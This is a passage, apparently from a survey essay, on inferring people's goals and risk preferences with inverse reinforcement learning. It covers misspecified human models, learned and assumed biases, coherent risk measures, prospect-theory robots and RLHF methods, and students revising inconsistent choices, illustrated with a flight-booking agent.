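*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled version of it, so behavior alone may not reveal the bias. It proposes active intervention as a remedy, and the two insurance offers are a simple example. Intervening is very useful in practice because it shows the learner behavior it would otherwise not see. The 2017 result still applies, though, because π already includes how she would respond to every possible offer. Interventions therefore narrow down the explanations only if the learner also makes some assumptions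 about what people are like.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and an agent can't learn them from observation alone. An agent might assume that the traveler would rather have more money than less, and that she usually does what she thinks will get her what she wants. These two assumptions eliminate the reversed explanation. With a third, that a purchase was a mistake if she drops it on learning the true odds, the agent can interpret the result of its first step.

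One objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is that people routinely work out what their friends want and when those friends are being foolish, and often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behavior.

That is a good defense of the theorem, but it also makes the theorem less alarming. If people already share the assumptions, a designer can write some of them down. A language model may also have learned many of them from human writing, where people often explain and criticize each other's choices. Treating those judgments as correct is itself a normative assumption, but an easy one to accept where nearly everyone agrees.

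People agree much less about the finer points. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. Ordinary human knowledge is enough to reject the idea that the traveler wants to lose her money, but probably not to decide whether overweighting a 1% chance is a mistake or part of what she wants.

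### Which errors a standard learner tolerates

Most IRL methods get around the impossibility result by assuming that people choose optimally or follow the logit rule. People do neither, so the learner's choice model is *misspecified*, meaning it doesn't match how they choose.

Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which mismatches are harmless by two standards. The weaker standard requires the learned reward function to have the same best plans as the true one, while the stricter requires it to rank all possible plans in the same order.

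A learner that assumes optimal behavior tolerates no mismatch under either standard. Even when a person does behave optimally, the learner can't recover their full ranking, because optimal behavior reveals only what they rank highest.

The logit learner does better. It correctly identifies the best plans as long as the person is always more likely to take the best action than any other, however she distributes her mistakes. But it recovers the full ranking only if she follows the logit rule and the learner is wrong about, at most, the amount of noise. A third common model, which assumes that people pursue reward while keeping their actions as random as possible, falls between the other two.

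Suppose the traveler likes the morning flight best, then the noon flight, then the night flight. The booking site lists the night flight first, so she picks it in most of her mistakes. She chooses the morning flight 60% of the time, noon 15% and night 25%. A logit learner identifies her favorite but infers that she prefers night to noon. If the morning flight sells out, the agent books the night flight instead of the noon flight. If the site's layout raised the night flight's share to 55%, the learner would also misidentify her favorite.

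Occasional mistakes do little harm, but a bias strong enough to make a worse option the most likely choice will mislead the learner no matter how much data it has. Some biases in risky choice are that strong. For example, if a person always makes both of the choices typical of the common ratio effect, no set of utilities makes both choices the better option.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for people who are still learning how to get what they want. An observer who assumes only that a person's performance will approach the best possible over time can identify her preferred action in each situation, but not how she ranks the others. Stronger assumptions, such as noisy rationality, allow guarantees about the whole reward function, and those guarantees depend on how often she encountered each situation.

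All three standard models fail, even under the weaker standard, if they use either the wrong discount rate (how much less a person values a reward for arriving later) or the wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. The second mismatch occurs if the learner assumes the traveler knows her chance of a hospital bill is 1%, when she thinks it is 2%.

### How much damage a small error can do

Under the 2023 standards, a learned reward function failed unless its best plans were exactly the right ones. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate or set of odds would give nearly correct goals, and left the question for later. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and found no such guarantee. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the odds can produce a distance of about 0.5 between two reward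 functions, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all plans identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

The reason is easier to see with an example. Suppose a learner believes that a tight connection fails one time in ten. It considers a reward function that gives −1,000 for making the connection and +9,000 for missing it. The average is

0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 9,000 = 0

so to this learner, the strange reward function predicts the same behavior as one that gives 0 either way. If the real chance of missing the connection is 11%, though, the average is 100. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand makes it 100,000. The learner's error is only one percentage point, but the reward function can magnify it without limit.

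Hardly anyone would rather miss a connection, so a learner can avoid this problem by excluding reward functions that imply that preference. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible goals might remove some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the person's real goals. Their theorems show what can go wrong when a learner considers every possible reward function, but not how often it goes wrong under sensible restrictions.

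They also proved that tiny changes in behavior can correspond to almost opposite goals. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, somebody who values A above B by 0.02 picks A about 50.5% of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference picks it about 49.5% of the time, so a change of one percentage point reverses the conclusion. If the person is that close to indifferent, getting her preference backwards does her almost no harm. But a nearly even split could also come from a strong preference and a lot of noise, in which case the same mistake would do her serious harm, and the learner can't tell which it is from her choices between A and B.

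Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They showed that, for any set of observed actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but whose goals are very far from the ones the learner infers. But this person must differ from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, and real biases are unlikely to match those actions so closely.

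Under an extra condition, they showed that small errors in the model lead only to small errors in the goals:

expected squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × mismatch between assumed and real behavior

The mismatch is an average over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of her actions peaks as the learner varies its estimate of her goals. The condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as some goal grows stronger, then becomes attractive again as that goal grows stronger still.

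Risk aversion can violate this condition because of the defect in the logit rule that Apesteguia and Ballester identified. A learner that estimates risk aversion with the ordinary logit rule therefore can't rely on the guarantee. Their version, which puts the error in the risk-aversion parameter r, would at least remove this violation.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, more accurate models of human behavior led to better inferences. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play toward how they really played. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and a person's attitudes to money, time and danger involve many more.

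Skalse and Abate object that the 2022 guarantee limits only the numerical difference between two reward functions. If all the rewards are small, two functions can be numerically close and still rank every plan in opposite orders. They add that the guarantee requires a single best-fitting reward function, which IRL rarely has. These are good reasons not to treat the guarantee as general, but they matter less for a learner that estimates a few parameters with a clear meaning, such as how many dollars the traveler would pay to avoid an hour of delay. A booking agent would therefore probably benefit more from obtaining accurate odds and restricting the possible goals than from collecting a longer purchase history.

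### When irrational choices reveal more

Irrational choices can hide a person's goals, but they can also reveal how strong a preference is, which perfectly rational choices may not. Suppose one person slightly prefers A to B, and another strongly prefers A. If both are perfectly rational, both always pick A, and nobody can tell from their choices whose preference is stronger. If both follow the logit rule with the same noise, the first might pick A 55% of the time and the second 95%.

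*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this idea with simulated people. Each planned using the standard calculation for optimal planning, with one part altered to produce a bias such as shortsightedness, excessive optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. A learner that knew the exact bias tried to infer the person's goals in 20 small, randomly generated environments. For all but one kind of bias, some degree of bias made the goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

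Their driving simulation shows how this can happen. The driver had one of four possible sets of goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so watching her provided only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and otherwise merged normally, so watching her provided 0.70 units.

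The exception was the bias modeled on prospect theory, the one closest to risk preferences. No version of it beat perfect rationality in the random environments. But the simulation included only a value function and left out probability weighting and shifting reference points, so it doesn't show whether the full theory would help or hinder a learner.

The benefits also depend on the learner having roughly the right model of people's biases. When Chan and colleagues gave it the standard logit model instead, its inferences about biased people could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias without knowing its strength was enough to do much better than the logit model, and even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness helped.

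The researchers had good reason to use simulated people, since checking an inference about a real person would have required knowing her true goals, and any way of finding those out depends on assumptions about her biases. But using simulated people means the results show only what a correct model could achieve, not whether anybody can build one for a real user.

### Assuming a known bias

One response is to build a well-documented bias into the learner's model of the chooser. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this with false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd if it arrives after a delay d. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, since the second is worth only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by about $3.44 to $3.23. Someone who discounts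 this way therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

In their main example, a person walks through a small town looking for lunch. She sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. On another day she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, and reaches the cafe. Over three trips she eats donuts twice and goes to the cafe once. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. A learner that allows for temptation assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% of the answers favored the cafe.

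The learner also accounts for the possibility that the chooser may not know which places are open. If a noodle shop near the cafe is closed, she may have been heading there and settled for the cafe when she found out. In a separate experiment, people who wrote their own explanations of a single trip mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the learner ranked the explanations similarly.

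This approach is easy to understand, and it can work with very few observations. But agreement with human judges is a weak test when the judges are almost evenly divided. The program also has a built-in normative assumption that a person wants whatever she would choose without the discounting, and someone who says she really does like donuts might reject it. A learner could treat insurance the same way, by building in probability weighting and removing it from its estimate of what the traveler wants, but this assumes that she would want it removed.

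Later work has made the built-in assumptions more flexible. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Gong and Zhang, that infers both people's goals and their beliefs about how the world works. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues used with video clips.) *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts how rational the learner assumes a person to be for each response. Earlier methods set this level for a whole scenario, so they also discounted the answers of people who had avoided the bias. Suppose a booking site advertises a tight connection with "Save 2 hours". If the traveler takes it, the agent could treat her choice as weak evidence of her preferences, because the wording may have influenced her. If she picks the long layover despite the wording, the agent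 should give her choice more weight.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant with that belief could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

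"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tries to learn the planner itself, meaning the way a person turns goals into choices. This is impossible without assumptions, so the paper makes mild ones. It first assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The same choices could still come from someone who has the opposite goals and plans as badly as possible, so the paper also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows her goals in some of the tasks.

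In the version with known goals, a neural network first learns to predict a person's actions from a map of the environment and its rewards. The researchers then hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that would make it reproduce her behavior in new environments. They tested the method on simulated people who had various biases and moved around a grid.

Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network only approximated planning, and its inaccuracies hurt the inferences much more than learning the biases helped. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need some biases built in and others learned.

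Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the size of that loss is probably out of date. Extra assumptions are still needed, though, because a more accurate network would fit the reversed explanation equally well. Peterson and colleagues' work on choices between gambles is closer to the middle ground, since they required their networks to take the form of psychological theories. But they trained the networks to predict choices, and accurate predictions don't show which part of a choice was a mistake.

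The assumption about known goals may be the most useful part for a booking agent. If the traveler pays $40 more for the same seat on the same flight, the agent can be fairly sure that she didn't want to pay more. It learns how carefully she compares prices and can use that to interpret her choices between flights that do differ. But people may not make the same mistakes everywhere, so someone who overlooks a cheaper ticket doesn't necessarily misjudge the chance of missing a connection.

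### Changing the questions

Another approach is to leave the learner's model unchanged and help people give answers that fit it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a delivery game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes.

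Someone comparing two routes might prefer the one that collects more points (the *partial return* model) or the one that wastes fewer opportunities (the *regret* model). A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may do well on partial return and badly on regret. A learner that assumes the wrong model will misread the person's answers. In the paper's lottery ticket example, a learner using partial return concludes that winning is better than losing, while one using regret concludes that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

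The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one model or the other. Displaying the relevant score beside each route worked for both models, but this requires already knowing people's goals, so it is only a proof of concept. Training people to calculate the score themselves also worked for both, with ten people in each group. The training carried over to a different game for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to calculate.

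The easiest method was to change the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift toward the partial return model. The question about decision-making shifted answers toward the regret model, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither new wording produced a significant shift toward its intended model, and one significantly shifted answers toward a different model.

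Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that the steered answers usually helped a learner recover the rules of the game. Training people in partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the learner that used those answers did worse than one that used answers from untrained people. A close fit between answers and model therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will recover the right goals.

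The researchers had taught participants what the points were worth, so they could be reasonably confident that a new question changed how people expressed their preferences and not the preferences themselves. A booking agent doesn't have this advantage. Asking a real traveler "Which flight is the more sensible decision?" might reveal what she wants more accurately, or it might make her answer as she thinks a sensible person should. The study also didn't model risk aversion, so it offers no direct evidence on how to ask about risk.

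Changing the question is still the easiest of the three approaches to try, and it deals well with false beliefs. An agent that states the odds in its question doesn't have to guess what the traveler thinks they are, provided that she reads and believes them. Stating the odds helps less with probability weighting, which can affect her choice even when she knows them, so the agent would still need a model of that bias. Wording also matters when the agent asks about past trips. If the traveler made a tight connection and got home early, the agent would learn more about how much risk she accepts by asking "Knowing only what you knew then, would you book it again?" than by asking "Are you glad you booked it?", because her answer to the second question would mostly reflect her luck.

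## Can a learner infer risk preferences together with goals?

IRL usually assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they maximize their average reward. A learner that assumes this has to explain a driver's consistent caution by changing the rewards it attributes to her, just as it might decide that the traveler enjoys owning insurance.

Suppose a driver can follow the car ahead closely or hang back. If she hangs back, she loses 5 points for the delay. If she follows closely, she loses nothing 98% of the time, but 2% of the time she has a collision and loses 100 points, for an average loss of 2. If she hangs back, a learner that assumes she minimizes her average loss has to infer that she loses at least 250 points in a collision, or no more than 2 by hanging back.

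Either invented cost explains this choice but can lead to wrong choices in other situations. Suppose the learner infers that the collision costs 250, and then the driver's brakes fail. She can either have the same collision or swerve into a ditch, which costs 150. Both outcomes are certain, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter, and the collision is better for her. An autopilot that had learned the invented cost would swerve into the ditch.

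*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, describes a broader version of this problem. If a learner leaves out something that affects people's choices, such as their beliefs or the constraints they face, its effects can end up in the learned reward.

### Replacing the average

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) let the learner infer the rule a person uses to turn an uncertain cost into a single number. They call any such rule a *risk measure*. Examples are the average and *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst fixed share of cases.

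Suppose an action costs 0, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The average cost is 2.8. The worst tenth of cases consists of the two bad outcomes, so the CVaR for that tenth is

(0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.10 = 28

Changing the share of worst cases that CVaR averages over gives a range of attitudes to risk. For following closely, the CVaR is 5.6 over the worst half of cases, 46 over the worst twentieth and 100 over the worst fiftieth. If the driver judges actions by their worst tenth, following closely has a CVaR above 5, the cost of hanging back, so she hangs back. The learner can therefore explain her caution while keeping the cost of a collision at 100.

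The average and CVaR are both *coherent risk measures*, which means that they follow four rules:

- If one option never costs more than another, it isn't riskier.
- Adding a sure cost raises the risk by exactly that cost.
- Multiplying every cost by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two uncertain costs together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

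The third rule is doubtful as a description of people. It implies that scaling up every cost never changes a choice, but Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious when the cash prizes grew.

Every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the highest average cost over some set of probabilities:

risk = the largest value of q₁·cost₁ + q₂·cost₂ + …, for any q in the set

For the worst-tenth CVaR, the set contains every list of probabilities that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as it really is. The most pessimistic list assigns probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2 to the costs 0, 10 and 100, which again gives an expected cost of 28. A person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains every possible list.

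A set of probabilities can also represent *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of not knowing the odds. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people choose the first urn when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, and also when offered $10 for drawing a black one. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but someone who considers a range of possible mixes and judges each bet by the worst one would make both.

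### Narrowing the set

When the learner knows the costs, it can start with every possible list of probabilities and use each observed action to rule some out. In the driver's case, the set is a range of collision probabilities, and only the top of the range affects her choices. If she hangs back at a cost of 5, the top must be at least 5%. If she follows closely on a morning when hanging back would cost 25, the top can't be above 25%.

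Finer actions, such as how hard she brakes, reveal more. For each action, Singh and colleagues calculate the highest average cost it could have under any probabilities that would make it her best choice. They then discard all probabilities that give it a higher average cost, because a driver who took those seriously would have acted differently. The remaining set always includes all the probabilities she does take seriously, so the learner may overestimate her caution but won't underestimate it. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the remaining set came close to the true one after about 20 observations.

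Learning costs and risk preferences together is harder because behavior depends on probabilities multiplied by costs. Treating a 2% chance of a collision as 20% has the same effect on one choice as raising the collision's cost from 100 to 1,000. The learner can begin to separate these explanations if outcomes involve several kinds of cost, such as delay and damage. Overweighting one outcome gives more weight to both its delay and its damage, while caring more about damage gives more weight to damage in every outcome. In a simulation with 200 observations, the estimated costs clustered tightly around the true ones, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

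Many observations add nothing, because they rule out probabilities that the learner has already discarded. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the learner influences which situations the person faces. It favors situations whose likely responses would trim the set from a new direction. In one example, its eighth observation trimmed an area that the passive method still hadn't reached after 47. A car that braked suddenly to study the driver behind it would be dangerous, but a booking agent could safely use the same idea to choose its questions. After seeing a dozen choices involving a 10% chance of a short delay, the agent should ask about a rare but expensive problem.

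### Ten drivers and an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car had a 10% chance of changing lanes, and otherwise was equally likely to speed up, slow down or do nothing. Participants knew the four maneuvers but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the learner and another to test its predictions. The learner estimated the set of probabilities along with the weight each driver gave to several costs, such as falling behind or accelerating jerkily. It allowed for drivers' mistakes with a version of the logit rule.

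The risk-sensitive learner predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral one for all ten drivers. Its errors were 3% to 22% smaller, with an average reduction of about 11%. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. This driver seemed to treat the chance of the lead car slowing down as anywhere from 50% to 85%, when it was really 30%. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and seemed risk-neutral, the two learners did about equally well.

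The study only partly supports the worry about invented costs. For one cautious driver, the risk-neutral learner put two and a half times as much weight on getting too close as the risk-sensitive learner did, and only about a third as much on falling behind. For the driver six car lengths back, both learners inferred similar costs, but the risk-neutral one predicted the driver's behavior badly. At one moment when the cars were fairly close, it predicted that this driver would narrow the gap further, while the risk-sensitive learner correctly predicted braking.

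The comparison may exaggerate the importance of risk preferences. The risk-neutral learner had to use the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. A driver who believes that the lead car will probably slow down has good reason to keep her distance even if she is indifferent to risk. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral learner that estimates each driver's beliefs. As with the traveler's medical insurance, a system that acts for the driver needs to tell a false belief from a dislike of risk, but the inferred set of probabilities mixes the two.

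### Results that fall short of expectations

A coherent risk measure has no reference point, so it can't represent someone who reacts differently to a gain and a loss. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, instead modeled a person who learns the value of each action from experience and reacts more strongly to disappointments than to pleasant surprises. After each result, she updates her estimate Q:

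new Q = old Q + learning rate × v(result − old Q)

The function v resembles prospect theory's value function, and the reference point is what she expected. (In longer tasks, the result includes the estimated value of whatever comes next.)

This kind of learning can make a good option look worthless. The traveler's tight connection saves two hours nine times out of ten and loses eight hours one time in ten, so it saves an hour on average. Suppose disappointments count 2.25 times as much as pleasant surprises of the same size, and v is otherwise a straight line. Her estimate settles where the two balance:

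0.9 × (2 − Q) = 2.25 × 0.1 × (Q + 8)

The solution is Q = 0, so she is indifferent between the two flights, even though she has experienced the true odds and the tight one saves time.

Ratliff and Mazumdar work backward from behavior by adjusting the parameters of v step by step until the model's choices resemble the person's. They demonstrated this on a grid of squares and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes, built from a company's real prices and travel times. The parameters are easy to interpret, which would help an agent explain its conclusions to a user. But Singh and colleagues object that methods like this fix the form of the value function in advance and require solving the person's whole planning problem again for each adjustment.

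### Separating the task from the attitude to risk

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, use one function for what a person is trying to achieve and another for her attitude to risk. Their model assumes that she maximizes the average value of

U(total reward)

where the reward describes the task and the utility function U describes how she feels about uncertainty in the total.

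Her choices can therefore depend on how much she has already won. Suppose she can take €50 or a 50% chance of €150. With U(x) = √x, she takes the €50 if she has nothing, since √50 ≈ 7.1 and half of √150 is about 6.1. If she has already won €1,000, she takes the gamble, because its expected utility is about 32.8, compared with 32.4 for the €50. Standard IRL assumes that people act the same way whenever they face the same situation, and it usually leaves past winnings out of its description of the situation. It would therefore treat these choices as inconsistent, although a single utility function produces both.

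Lazzati and Metelli then ask whether a learner that knows the reward can recover U. It can't if nothing is uncertain, because any U that rises with the reward leads to the same choices. For example, a traveler who chooses between two flights that never run late reveals nothing about her attitude to risk.

When outcomes are uncertain, each choice narrows the range of possible utility functions. If U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, and a person prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100, then U(40) is at least 0.5. If she also prefers a 70% chance of $100 to the sure $40, U(40) is at most 0.7. But U(80) could still be anything between U(40) and 1. The paper proves that a utility function can explain someone's behavior perfectly in one environment and still predict the wrong choices when the odds or rewards change.

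Watching the person in several environments reduces the problem. In this example, a learner that could vary the odds until she was indifferent would know U(40) exactly, and it could trace the rest of the curve by repeating this with other sure amounts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar result for goals. If the environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, what the learner infers will carry over to new ones, even if it can't fully identify the reward function.

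Real bookings vary the odds, the prices and the hours at stake at once, so they are much less informative than this. Lazzati and Metelli consider learning the reward and the utility together the most interesting version of the problem and the hardest, and leave it for later work. Their model also has the weaknesses of expected utility theory, so it can't explain the common ratio effect.

### Robots that expect people to be cautious

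*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gave robots a prospect-theory model of their human partners. In an online survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, most people stopped, which was the better choice on average. Most people also stopped when the chance was 5%, even though accelerating was then better on average. The prospect-theory model fitted this behavior well, but a risk-neutral model with logit noise can't predict it, because it always gives the better option at least a 50% chance.

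That good fit is weak evidence, because the researchers judged each model on the same choices they had used to fit it. The prospect-theory model has several extra parameters, and they fit it only to the shares of people who stopped or accelerated.

The second task was a better test of whether the model is useful. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people in an online study chose the stable tower, and the ten people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials. A robot that modeled its partners as risk-neutral kept reaching for the cups they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, people finished sooner and rated the work as more efficient, and the arm traveled a shorter distance. But a robot that only stored which tower people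 usually build should have done just as well.

Prospect theory with its usual parameters would have wrongly predicted that people would gamble on the unstable tower. With Tversky and Kahneman's medians, that tower has a value of about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0. The robot needed parameters fitted to choices in this task. The usual parameters may have failed because people learned the odds by watching towers fall rather than from a stated percentage.

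In both tasks, the experimenters had set the rewards, so the robot had to learn only how people responded to risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tried to learn goals and risk preferences together, using simulated people who compared the actions of a robot moving through a crowd. Each action could lead to different amounts of progress, different distances from pedestrians and sometimes a collision. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated its parameters along with the goals chose better actions in new scenes than one that assumed expected utility. When they followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because the extra parameters made learning less efficient. These experiments don't show which model suits real people.

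### Prospect theory in language-model training

Some methods for training language models also draw on prospect theory, but they don't learn anybody's risk preferences. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method, trains a model on outputs that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. For each output, it divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under an earlier reference copy. It treats the logarithm of this ratio as the "outcome" and passes it through a value function with a reference point. The gains and losses are therefore changes in how likely the model is to produce some text, not money or time that a user might gain or lose.

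Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add probability weighting in *Humanline*. They assume that people overestimate how often a model will produce extreme outputs, and they adjust the training to imitate this distortion. In instruction-following tests, the adjustment closed the gap between models trained on a fixed set of existing data and models trained on their own fresh outputs, which normally did better.

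This may be a good way to train a language model, but it uses the same typical parameters for everyone. Liu and colleagues say that inferring how a person perceives the probabilities of so many possible outputs would be intractable. A booking agent trained this way could write replies that the traveler likes without having learned whether she would risk $900 on a nonrefundable ticket.

### Does one risk preference explain everything a person does?

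Methods for inferring risk preferences usually explain all of a person's behavior with one utility function, one set of probabilities or one set of prospect-theory parameters. The experiments barely test whether one is enough. Singh and colleagues used one minute of driving to predict another minute of the same task. Kwon and colleagues found that their drivers looked risk-averse when the light seldom turned red and risk-neutral when it usually did, although these were estimates for the whole group. These experiments don't outweigh the insurance data, which gave an agent little reason to expect one risk preference to cover very different decisions.

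But varied behavior can come from stable preferences. In the €50 example, only the past winnings changed. People may also look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its learner infers a single reward function but lets how far ahead people plan vary from moment to moment.

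| Learner | Crossing: actions predicted correctly | Overtaking: actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with no limit on planning | 55% | 63% |
| Planning distance fixed within each attempt | 62% | 68% |
| Planning distance varies from moment to moment | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Someone who steps in front of a car may therefore be failing to look ahead rather than accepting a known risk. The evidence for this is only moderate. The inferred planning distance is a product of the model, and on the highway task its shift near other cars reproduced only weakly between training runs. Direct imitation also predicted individual actions better than any of the learners that inferred goals, though it doesn't identify what people were trying to achieve. The study didn't include a model of risk preferences, so it doesn't show which explanation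 is better.

Other recent methods allow the preferences themselves to vary. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that the data may come from several types of people. When the researchers mixed behavior from two simulated types with different terrain preferences, a model with two types explained it better than a model with one. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) predicts a range of possible preferences for each context. One example is a ride-sharing driver who ignores the recommended route, which makes the platform's estimated arrival time wrong. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random, so the same action can be worth different amounts on different occasions. They learn the spread of rewards, but in their main experiments they fix the attitude to risk in advance,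 as the CVaR for the worst 5% of cases.

These methods can describe conflicting data without averaging it into one preference. Suppose the traveler accepts a 15% chance of missing a connection when she travels alone, but only 2% when she travels with her children. A learner that fits one limit to all her trips might choose about 8%, which is too cautious for trips alone and too risky for trips with her children. If it allows two types of trip, it can fit a separate limit to each.

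A learner that is too flexible can explain every odd booking with a made-up preference, much as a risk-neutral learner explains them with made-up costs. The agent should therefore start with one risk preference for each kind of decision and split it only if the split also improves predictions of bookings it didn't use for fitting. Here it could also ask her whether she is more careful when she travels with her children.

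## Which contradictions would people correct on reflection?

Even an agent that predicts the traveler's choices perfectly has to decide which of them to imitate. If she books a tight connection because she thinks the time saved is worth the risk, the agent should book it too. If she books it because she underestimated the chance of missing her flight, she would probably want the agent to choose differently. The agent could make either of two errors: repeating her mistakes on every trip or overruling a real preference.

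A person's behavior can't show which of her contradictions are mistakes and which reflect her real preferences without normative assumptions, but the agent could show her a contradiction and ask. Someone who makes both choices in the common ratio effect might change one when she sees them together, or say she meant both. Economists have run this experiment in several ways, and the answers depend a good deal on how they asked.

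### Showing students their own contradictions

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. In one version, students had to imagine choosing at 35 between $100,000 a year to spend from age 65 and a riskier investment that was equally likely to do well or badly. If the investment had done well by 50, they could lock in $150,000 a year or take an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it had done badly, they could take $72,000 for sure or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

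The researchers presented these choices in seven formats. One format drew a plan as a series of coin flips, and another multiplied out the chances and showed them in a single list. The format doesn't affect what a plan pays, but the students' first choices differed between these two formats 26% of the time.

Each format differed from the next in one simple way, and under expected utility theory none of these differences should affect what people choose. Economists call such a requirement an *axiom*. Under another axiom, *transitivity*, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. If a student chose C over A instead, the three choices formed a cycle.

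The researchers then showed the students their conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both situations or differently. The students could change one choice, both or neither. The researchers also included pairs of consistent choices, to see how often students changed an answer merely because they were asked about it.

Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole process. Across both sessions, they revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% at the end, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The median student began with six inconsistencies and finished with one.

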